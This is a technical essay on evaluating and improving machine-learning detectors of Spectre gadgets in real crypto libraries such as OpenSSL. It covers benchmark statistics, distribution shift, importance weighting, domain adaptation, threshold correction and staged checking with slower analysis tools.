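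Real gadgets are rarely independent. If a library uses the same macro for reading a table in five places, the detector will probably catch all five copies or none. If thirty gadgets come from six such families and the results within each family are identical, they count as only six independent gadgets, and the limit rises from 9.5% to 39%. If the results within a family have a correlation of 0.5, the formula from the section on the synthetic corpus gives an effective number of 10 and a limit of 26%.

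The first OpenSSL scan found 379 potential gadgets, but many are copies, because OpenSSL's build compiles many source files several times, once for each library that uses them. For example, `ex_data` is listed four times with eight detections each, and `mem_sec` twice with 21 each. Counting each source file once, at its highest number of detections, reduces the total to 122.

The functions in the final test come from a single program, so they should contain fewer copies. If all 720 vulnerable functions were independent, 14 misses would give a confidence interval for the miss rate of about 1% to 3%. If they came in groups of ten with a within-group correlation of 0.3 (both numbers are invented), the effective sample size would be 195 and the interval would be about 0.5% to 5%, which would still be a good result. Clustering is a much bigger problem for a benchmark with 30 gadgets than for one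 with 720.

When a detector misses some gadgets, the tester can get a confidence interval for recall without guessing the correlation. The tester draws whole families at random with replacement, computes the recall on them, repeats this a thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results. This doesn't work when the detector misses none, because every repetition gives a recall of 100%. The formula above, with n as the number of families, is then a cautious substitute.

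### What the result can settle

An external benchmark can show that a detector fails on a particular library. Crafty does this for FastSpec at its published threshold, at least if SpecFuzz's labels are roughly right. One clear failure refutes the claim that a detector works on real code in general, but one success isn't enough to establish it.

An external benchmark can rank detectors that a synthetic test may be too easy to separate. When Biringa and colleagues trained five classifiers on FastSpec's gadgets, the F1 scores ranged from 0.964 to 1.000. The top three were within 0.002 of each other, a difference of only a couple of errors on a test set of about 1,000 examples.

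Ranking detectors by their scores on their own test sets can put them in the wrong order. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) trained six model architectures on eight datasets of source code and tested them on an independent benchmark called BenchVul. One model trained on the BigVul dataset had an accuracy of 0.776 on BigVul's own test set but only 0.519 on BenchVul. Another combination of architecture and dataset had an accuracy of 0.584 on its own test set but 0.767 on BenchVul.

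Even on identical labels, the ranking can depend on the share of vulnerable code. *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested VulnLens, a detector in which one language model writes explanations of a function and another classifies it. The external test set had 250 vulnerable and 250 safe C and C++ functions, and the researchers removed exact copies of training functions from it. The last two columns below apply the measured rates to code in which 1% of functions are vulnerable:

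| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy, half vulnerable | Accuracy, 1% vulnerable | Precision, 1% vulnerable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VulnLens | 64.8% | 32.0% | 66.4% | 68.0% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34.8% | 17.2% | 58.8% | 82.3% | 2.0% |

VulnLens is 7.6 points more accurate than DeepSeek on the balanced set. When only 1% of the samples are vulnerable, DeepSeek is more accurate, but the two models' alarms are equally unreliable. VulnLens finds almost twice as many vulnerabilities and raises almost twice as many false alarms, so it behaves much like the same detector with a lower threshold. Which is better depends on how many alarms someone can check, and judging that requires the recall and false-positive rate rather than the accuracy on a balanced set.

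The third use is to measure how much performance drops from the synthetic test to the real one. For this, both tests have to use the same window, threshold and way of counting, but FastSpec's tests don't. Its synthetic test scored sequences of up to 250 tokens, while its OpenSSL test scored each whole function by its highest-scoring 80-token window. Subtracting one recall from the other would therefore mix the effect of the different code with the effect of the different scoring.

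### What it leaves open

A result on OpenSSL 3 doesn't carry over to BearSSL or even to another build of OpenSSL. The first scan covered only general OpenSSL code that handles memory, text strings and parameters. It didn't test the classifier on AES rounds or big-number multiplication, where OpenSSL differs most from ordinary software. A different compiler can also add or remove a leak, and a different processor can change whether a gadget has time to work.

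The score doesn't show gadgets that the reference tool missed. In the OpenSSL test, FastSpec raised only one alarm that SpecFuzz hadn't. If SpecFuzz missed 50 vulnerable functions among the 2,500 labelled safe, FastSpec missed at least 49 of them too. Its recall would then be about 92% instead of 98%, but the published score wouldn't change.

The overall drop in performance doesn't show what caused it. Label shift alone can't explain a fall in recall at a fixed threshold, because it doesn't change recall. The fall could come from unfamiliar instructions (covariate shift), identical windows whose correct label depends on the caller (concept shift), or labeling errors.

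The external test of VulDec changed both the functions and the form of the input. Grasso and colleagues point out that the detectors received original source code in the first test and noisy decompiled code in the external one. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the loss came from each change.

### Changing one thing at a time

To find the cause, a tester can start from a test the detector passes and change one factor at a time. The recalls in this table are invented:

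| Test | What is new to the detector | What stays the same | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| baseline | nothing except the particular variants | everything else | 98% |
| compiler | a compiler left out of training | seeds, surrounding code, type of flaw | 95% |
| library | the code around the gadget | seeds, compiler, type of flaw | 90% |
| seed family | the way the gadget works | compiler, surrounding code, type of flaw | 74% |
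| vulnerability class | the type of flaw | compiler, surrounding code | 30% |

In this example, new padding or a new compiler would hardly matter, and the best investment would be more seeds.

Recompiling a gadget can remove its leak, so the tester has to confirm that an attack still works on the new version before counting it as vulnerable. For the library row, the baseline should be the same gadgets inserted into a library the detector was trained on. Otherwise, the result reflects the effect of insertion as well as the change of library. A new vulnerability class always comes with new seeds, so its 30% should be compared with the 74% for new seeds, not with the 98%. Every test also needs repaired copies of the gadgets as safe examples, because a detector that flags everything would have 100% recall in all five rows.

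Using the same gadgets on both sides of a comparison makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose a tester compiles 200 independent gadgets with a familiar compiler and a new one. The detector gives the same answer for 186 of them, finds 12 only in the familiar version and finds 2 only in the new one, so its recall is 5 percentage points lower with the new compiler. If the compiler made no difference, the 14 disagreements should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1% of the time.

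The loss from two changes together may not equal the sum of their separate losses. Suppose recall falls from 98% to 95% with a new compiler, to 90% with a new library and to 70% with both. Adding the separate losses of 3 and 8 points would predict 87%. The other 17 points come from the combination, perhaps because the detector can handle an unusual gadget or unusual surroundings but not both. Testing every combination of four factors takes 16 tests if each has just two settings. Testing each change alone, then combining the two that matter most for the library in question, takes fewer tests.

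Ievtushenko and colleagues built something close to this for C and C++ source code, and their approach is worth copying. They defined fix patterns by grouping the changed lines of each patch by the short character sequences they contain, separately for each type of flaw, because comparing whole functions would mostly have grouped code by project and naming style. They first withheld entire projects, then the flaws disclosed in 2024 from the remaining data, then some of the fix patterns. They always kept a vulnerable function and its patched version together.

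This order puts every pair into only one test group, but it doesn't fully separate the causes. They withheld projects first, so a pair from a withheld project may also date from 2024 or have a new fix pattern. The low accuracy on unseen projects could partly reflect those differences. Isolating the effect of the project would require keeping only the pairs whose fix pattern and period are also in the training set, which would leave a smaller sample.

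### Keeping one library untouched

A tester who runs these experiments will be tempted to improve the detector between runs, and each improvement fits it slightly more closely to the test data. Suppose 20 versions of a detector all have a true recall of 80%, and the tester tries each on the same 30 gadgets. If their errors are independent, there's a 60% chance that at least one version finds 28 or more, for a measured recall of at least 93%. Versions of one detector tend to make the same errors, so the real effect is smaller, but the best version's measured recall will still tend to be too high.

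The remedy is to set one library aside at the start. None of its code goes into the safe examples or the pre-training data. The team fixes the window, the threshold, the disassembler settings and the labelling rules, then runs the detector on that library once. Nobody looks at the detector's scores on it before then. If the team changes the detector after a disappointing result, it needs a new library to test the next version.

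BoringSSL would be a poor external benchmark for a detector tuned on OpenSSL, because the two libraries share so much code. BearSSL would be better, though its portable C wouldn't test the detector on hand-written assembly.

### Renaming registers and adding no-ops

Testing a detector on edited copies of examples it already classifies correctly takes less work than testing it on an external benchmark, and is easy to mistake for it. The tester replaces `r8` with `r10` throughout, or inserts `nop` instructions, which do nothing, and checks whether the answers stay the same.

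This tests invariance, meaning whether the detector ignores changes that don't affect the leak. Compilers choose registers differently all the time, so a detector that fails because it depends on the choice will make mistakes on real code. Passing is very weak evidence that the detector works, because a program that labels everything safe also passes every invariance test.

The `nop` test would be especially weak for FastSpec because `nop` is one of the instructions that Tol and colleagues insert at random to create the training gadgets. The modified examples would look much like FastSpec's training data. They would still have Kocher's bounds check and array reads, but no new kinds of gadget, no AES rounds and no callers that determine whether an index is dangerous.

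Li and colleagues trained a source-code detector to withstand their rewriting tool, and the training cut its miss rate on rewritten programs from 68.1% to 19.2%. But the rewritten programs came from the same collection as the training programs, so the 19.2% doesn't predict what share of vulnerabilities the detector would miss in a library outside that collection.

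## Reducing the loss on real code

Library code is free to download, so the remedies that take the least work use it without labels. The others need newly generated examples, labelled gadgets, or extra work at every scan.

| Remedy | What it costs | Shift it addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| importance weighting | unlabelled library code, a new training run | covariate |
| pre-training on library code | the same, plus some hours of computing | covariate |
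| domain-adversarial training | unlabelled library code, a new training run | covariate, if vulnerable code is about equally common on both sides |
| more realistic generated examples | engineering, and a leak test for every example | covariate, and clues that hold only in the corpus |
| a new threshold | an estimate of the base rate, or a few dozen labelled gadgets | label, and scores that all move together |
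| labelled real training examples | expert time for every label | all three, as far as the window shows the difference |
| abstaining on unfamiliar windows | a check of every window set aside | covariate |
| a slower second tool | computing time at every scan | label, and concept where the tool traces the missing facts |

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting keeps the corpus as it is but makes some examples count for more during training. Let ℓ(h(x), y) be the penalty for detector h on window x with label y. The average penalty on the library is

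R_T(h) = Σ p_T(x) p_T(y | x) ℓ(h(x), y)

Under covariate shift, p_S(y | x) can replace p_T(y | x). Multiplying and dividing by p_S(x) then gives

R_T(h) = Σ p_S(x) p_S(y | x) · w(x) ℓ(h(x), y), where w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the corpus, with each example weighted by the density ratio w(x). Minimizing it therefore minimizes the loss on the library, without any library labels. The derivation assumes that p(y | x) is the same for the corpus and the library. It also assumes that p_S(x) is above zero wherever p_T(x) is, so the corpus must cover everything in the library.

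The domain classifier described earlier can estimate the ratio. If it was trained on equal numbers of corpus and library windows, and c(x) is its estimated probability that window x came from the library, then w(x) = c(x) / (1 − c(x)). A window with c(x) = 0.8 gets a weight of 4.

Large weights make the result depend on few examples. Suppose carry-chain windows make up 1% of the corpus and half of the library. Their weight is 0.5 / 0.01 = 50, and the weight of everything else is about 0.5. In a corpus of 10,000 windows, the effective sample size is

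N_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w² = (100 × 50 + 9,900 × 0.5)² / (100 × 50² + 9,900 × 0.5²) ≈ 392

The weighted average is about as noisy as an ordinary average over 392 windows. A single training example can dominate the result in extreme cases, according to *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017).

A synthetic corpus may well be an extreme case. Suppose the domain classifier is 99.9% accurate and assigns 99.9% probability to each prediction. Of 10,000 corpus windows, it misclassifies ten as library code, which gives them weights of 999, while the other 9,990 get weights of 0.001. The effective sample size is then about 10.

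One way to limit the damage is to raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1, a method that *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces to Shimodaira. With a power of ½, the effective sample size in the carry-chain example rises from 392 to about 5,970. But the carry chains' share of the total weight drops from half to 9%, so the weighted training data no longer matches the library.

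Researchers are still working on how to handle large ratios. *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu, 2023) weights the target examples as well as the training examples, and its error bounds show a much larger effective sample size than ordinary reweighting. Much of the older theory assumes that the ratio is bounded or already known (*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, 2026), and neither assumption is safe for assembly.

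No weight helps with instructions that the corpus lacks. If no training window contains `aesenc`, there is no example to give the weight to. Suppose a quarter of the library's windows contain such instructions. Then

R_T = weighted penalty on the corpus + 0.25 × average penalty on the unseen windows

and the corpus contains no information about the second term. *Mandoline* (2021) describes a milder version of this problem, in which the corpus has a few examples of the right kind and weighting makes far too much of them.

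Weighting FastSpec's whole corpus would nearly remove the gadgets from training. They are all generated and look unlike library code, so their importance weights would be close to zero, while the safe Linux functions would keep substantial weights. The detector would then learn to classify everything as safe. Weighting only the safe examples avoids this and might reduce false alarms, but it gives the detector no new information about real gadgets.

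### Weights in neural networks

Even accurate importance weights may have little effect on a neural network that can fit every training example. Weights matter more for a model that can't, such as a straight line fitted to curved data, because they determine where it makes its errors.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but it faded later. The same happened when they fine-tuned BERT to recognize paraphrases. L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

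FastSpec's classifier also separates its classes almost perfectly, so the effect of importance weights would probably fade during training too, although its fine-tuning may be too short for that. Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes instead of using density ratios, so their evidence is indirect. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), tested importance weighting under covariate shift on images and found that it hardly changed accuracy. But its networks generalized badly with or without the shift, and its authors doubt that their data suited the question.

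The weights can still help choose between detectors. Importance-weighted cross-validation applies them to the errors on held-out corpus windows, so it doesn't depend on how the network was trained. It has the same problem with small effective sample sizes.

### Pre-training on unlabelled library code

FastSpec's language model first learned to predict masked tokens without labels, and that step can include code from the target library. `adcx` would then appear among the same registers and multiplications as `adc`, and the model might give the two similar vectors. What the detector later learns about one would partly carry over to the other. The new instructions need to be added to the vocabulary first, because otherwise they all share the same "unknown" token.

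Pre-training on the library by predicting masked tokens helps only where instructions that appear in similar surroundings also have similar effects on leaks. It can't teach a model that `serialize` stops speculation and `vzeroall` doesn't, because the task includes no information about leaks. The final test also needs a different library, since the model has already seen this one during pre-training.

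Unlabelled code can also help translate the target code into the kind the classifier was trained on. Ahmad and Luo (2024), in *Unsupervised Binary Code Translation*, wanted to use detectors trained on x86 code to scan ARM programs, for which labels are scarce. They compiled five open-source packages, including OpenSSL, for both processors. Their system learns a vector for every instruction on each processor and aligns the two sets of vectors. A translator then learns to convert ARM basic blocks (stretches of code with no jumps in or out except at the ends) to x86, without labels or matched pairs of blocks.

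Ahmad and Luo compared the translations with x86 code compiled from the same source. The average BLEU score, which measures overlap in wording and has a maximum of 1, was 0.76 to 0.77. They also report that a detector trained on x86 found all the vulnerable ARM functions in their test.

This is adaptation on binaries, but both sides were real code compiled from the same packages, so the gap was probably narrower than the one between a synthetic corpus and a library. The translations also contain mistakes that could matter for gadgets. In one of the three published examples, the ARM code calls a function named `STARTSWITH_0`, but the translation calls `_STRCMP`. In the padded gadget shown earlier, changing one register in the last load was enough to remove the leak. The system also translates each basic block separately, so the translated bounds check of a gadget may use a different register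 for the index than its two reads do.

### Domain-adversarial training

Domain-adversarial training tries to make the detector blind to where a window came from. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) presents the original design, which has three parts. A feature extractor turns each window into a vector, a label predictor uses the vector to find vulnerabilities, and a domain classifier uses the same vector to guess whether the window came from the corpus or the library. The feature extractor trains to minimize

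(penalty of the label predictor) − β × (penalty of the domain classifier)

so it keeps whatever helps to find vulnerabilities and removes whatever reveals the origin. A "gradient reversal layer" in front of the domain classifier does this. It passes the vectors through unchanged, but multiplies the training signal by −β on the way back. Only the corpus needs labels.

Domain adaptation can help between real projects. *Cross Project Software Vulnerability Detection via Domain Adaptation and Max-Margin Principle* (2022) tested detectors that were trained on source code from FFmpeg, a video program, and applied to the image library LibPNG. Without adaptation, the F1 was 75%. Matching the two projects by MMD raised it to 77.8%, and the paper's own method raised it to 93.3%, so alignment alone doesn't guarantee a large gain.

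Matching the distributions of the vectors can also do harm if vulnerable code is much rarer in the library than in the corpus. If the two distributions are identical, the detector flags the same share of windows in both. Suppose half of the corpus is vulnerable and 1% of the library is. A detector that is perfect on the corpus then flags half of the library, and at least 49% of the library's windows are false alarms. A detector that flags fewer windows makes errors on the corpus instead, since its error rates on the corpus and the library always add up to at least 49%. To make the distributions match, the extractor has to give safe library windows the same vectors as gadgets, so the detector can't tell them apart.

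Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general version:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²

Here d_Y is the distance between the label distributions and d_Z is the distance between the vector distributions, both measured as the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The bound holds when d_Y is at least d_Z. With perfect alignment, it gives 14% for the example above, which is weaker than 49%, but it also covers partial alignment.

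In experiments with handwritten digits and photographed house numbers, target accuracy rose quickly within the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, even as source accuracy kept improving. Without target labels, nobody would know when to stop training. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls such methods "fundamentally flawed" when the label distributions differ.

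Removing some of the vulnerable examples from the training corpus before alignment reduces the problem, if you can estimate how common gadgets are in the library. Suppose you reduce these examples to 1% of the corpus, but the true share in the library is 0.05%. A perfectly aligned detector that makes no errors on the corpus would flag 1,000 of 100,000 library windows, at least 950 of them wrongly, which is few enough for a second tool to check.

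### Generating more realistic examples

Better generated examples can cover instructions that weighting can't. A team could insert gadgets next to carry chains and AES rounds, and add a repaired copy of each gadget so that the detector can't infer the label from the surrounding code. This works only if the generator produces the kinds of gadget that occur in libraries. If it only varies the code around the same 15 seeds, the detector may still miss gadgets that work differently from those seeds.

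The most extensive recent evidence comes from research on data other than assembly code. In *Taming Data Challenges in ML-based Security Tasks Using Generative AI* (2026), Kanchi, Mangaokar and colleagues added generated examples to real training data for seven security tasks, such as classifying malware and detecting hijacked internet routes. They tested six existing generators and their own, Nimai. Each example was a row of numbers describing a program, a network or its traffic.

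The route-hijacking task had only 180 training examples, 17 of them hijackers. Nimai raised the F-score for hijackers by 32.6%, from 60.5% to about 80%. The worst generator lowered it by 71.7%, to about 17%. SMOTE, a much simpler method that interpolates between existing examples, raised it by 12.6%. Five of the six existing generators did not work at all on at least one task.

Most generators also failed to help on three tasks where Kanchi and colleagues suspect overlapping classes, wrong labels or sparse features. When they deliberately mislabeled 20% of one class in the hijacking data, generators that had helped before lowered the F-score by up to 37%. Generators may also fail to help window classifiers, because identical windows with opposite labels are an extreme form of class overlap.

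Another experiment is closer to the library problem. The classifier learned to sort malware into families from one month's samples, then had to classify malware from later months. Performance was worst in months 5 and 6:

| Training data | Macro F1, month 5 | Macro F1, month 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| original samples | 36.4% | 33.6% |
| plus a few labelled newer samples | 34.4% | 33.4% |
| plus samples generated from the originals | 58.0% | 43.1% |
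| plus samples generated from both | 59.8% | 53.9% |

The few newly labelled samples (between 9 and 64) didn't help by themselves. Using them as starting points for generated samples helped considerably in month 6, but generating from both old and new samples brought no improvement in the other ten months. These results are somewhat optimistic, because Kanchi and colleagues tried new labels from each earlier month and report the best result.

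Kanchi and colleagues give a generated example the label of the class or sample it came from. This is riskier for assembly because a slightly altered gadget often stops leaking. Only 5% of FastSpec's compiled mutants passed the attack tests, so without such tests most of the new "vulnerable" examples could have been mislabeled.

### Resetting the threshold

If only the share of vulnerable code has changed, Bayes' rule corrects the scores without any labelled windows. Let π_S and π_T be the shares of vulnerable windows in the corpus and the library. Then

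corrected odds = s / (1 − s) × [π_T / (1 − π_T)] / [π_S / (1 − π_S)]

This correction lowered the score of the table-lookup window in the first section from 95% to 16%. It assumes that the scores were accurate probabilities on the corpus. It lowers all scores, which helps in deciding how many alarms to check, but it doesn't change the ranking.

With labelled gadgets from real libraries, a team can also correct for score shifts with other causes. The simplest method is to set the threshold at the lowest score among n known gadgets. If the next gadget is like the known ones, the chance that it scores lower is 1 / (n + 1), or 9% for ten gadgets and 3% for thirty. However, an unlucky sample can set the threshold too high. With ten independent gadgets, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 26%, the same as for a test that detects all ten of its gadgets.

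The rule fails if the detector no longer ranks gadgets above safe code. One gadget with a score of 0.01 would lower the threshold so far that the detector might flag most of the library. A new threshold would probably not have helped much on Crafty, where FastSpec did little better than random selection at its usual threshold.

### Adding labelled real examples

Training on labelled library code is the most direct remedy, because it gives the detector both the new inputs and their correct labels. It can correct even a concept shift on average, since the detector can learn that a certain window is usually harmless in libraries. However, the detector still can't distinguish between two identical windows with different labels.

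Adding real functions to VulGNN's synthetic training set sharply raised its accuracy, but that took about 42,000 functions. It's hard to say how many real functions a detector needs in general. *When Labels Are Scarce* (Khalal, Fettal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 studies of vulnerability detection with few labels, but didn't pool their results because the studies often gave incomplete accounts of how many labels they used, how they split the data and how much computing they needed.

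Random labelling is a poor way to find gadgets. If 50 of 100,000 windows are gadgets, a random sample of 10,000 contains about five, and checking the whole sample at ten minutes per window takes nearly 1,700 hours. Kanchi and colleagues instead labelled samples on which the classifier was unsure, with confidence scores between 0.3 and 0.7. In a library, this would miss any gadget that the classifier confidently rejects, for example with a score of 0.01, so some of the labelling effort should go to windows that look unlike the training data, whatever their score.

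A few real examples also have little influence in a large corpus. Two hundred labelled windows among 1.2 million gadgets are less than 0.02% of the training data. Training on the real windows last gives them more influence, but the detector may then memorize them.

For ordinary bugs, researchers can reuse existing labels. Grasso and colleagues took labelled functions from DiverseVul, which has no complete programs to compile, and got the compilable code from Debian's source packages. Arasteh and Hauser built Debian packages with and without a security patch. Old packages needed outdated build environments, and some patches no longer matched the code. Neither approach yields labels for Spectre gadgets, so labelling those still requires an attack or an analysis tool.

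### Abstaining on unfamiliar windows

A detector can also decline to score windows that are too far from its training data. In Ievtushenko and colleagues' test on real source code, predictions for the farthest tenth of functions were no better than guessing, so setting those functions aside would have lost little. But distance predicted errors on individual functions poorly, and many wrong answers would have remained.

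Abstaining on unfamiliar code helps only if the errors are concentrated there. It does not help with concept shift, because a window such as `test ecx, ecx` followed by a jump looks familiar whether or not `ecx` is secret.

The classifier doesn't check the windows it abstains on, so they may still be unsafe. If a quarter of a library's 100,000 windows contain instructions missing from the synthetic corpus, abstaining on them leaves 25,000 for another method to check. Many of these would come from AES and big-number code, which handles secret keys.

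### Passing alarms to a slower tool

Tol and colleagues suggest checking FastSpec's alarms with a slower program analysis. This can correct false alarms caused by concept shift and those that accumulate because gadgets are rare. It works only if the analysis supports the code being checked, and several such tools handle vector instructions badly.

Take the library with 50 gadgets among 100,000 windows again. Suppose the second tool confirms 90% of the gadgets it receives and clears 95% of the false alarms:

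| First stage | Gadgets passed on | False alarms passed on | Gadgets confirmed | False alarms left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| recall 80%, false-positive rate 6% | 40 | 5,997 | 36 | 300 |
| lower threshold: recall 96%, false-positive rate 20% | 48 | 19,990 | 43 | 1,000 |
| none: the tool checks everything | 50 | 99,950 | 45 | 4,998 |

In the first row, the second tool raises precision from 0.7% to about 11% but lowers recall from 80% to 72% (0.80 × 0.90). Even a perfect second tool would confirm only 40 of the 50 gadgets, because it doesn't receive the ten that the detector missed.

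Lowering the threshold recovers most of these gadgets but requires more computing time. If the tool needs 30 seconds per window, the first row takes about 50 hours, the second about 170 and the third about 830.

Sending the tool the windows on which the detector abstained can also help. If six of the ten missed gadgets are in those windows, the tool would confirm about five of them. Spot checks of the windows that raise no alarm are unlikely to reveal that gadgets were missed. Without abstention, there are about 94,000 such windows and only ten are gadgets, so a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of containing any.
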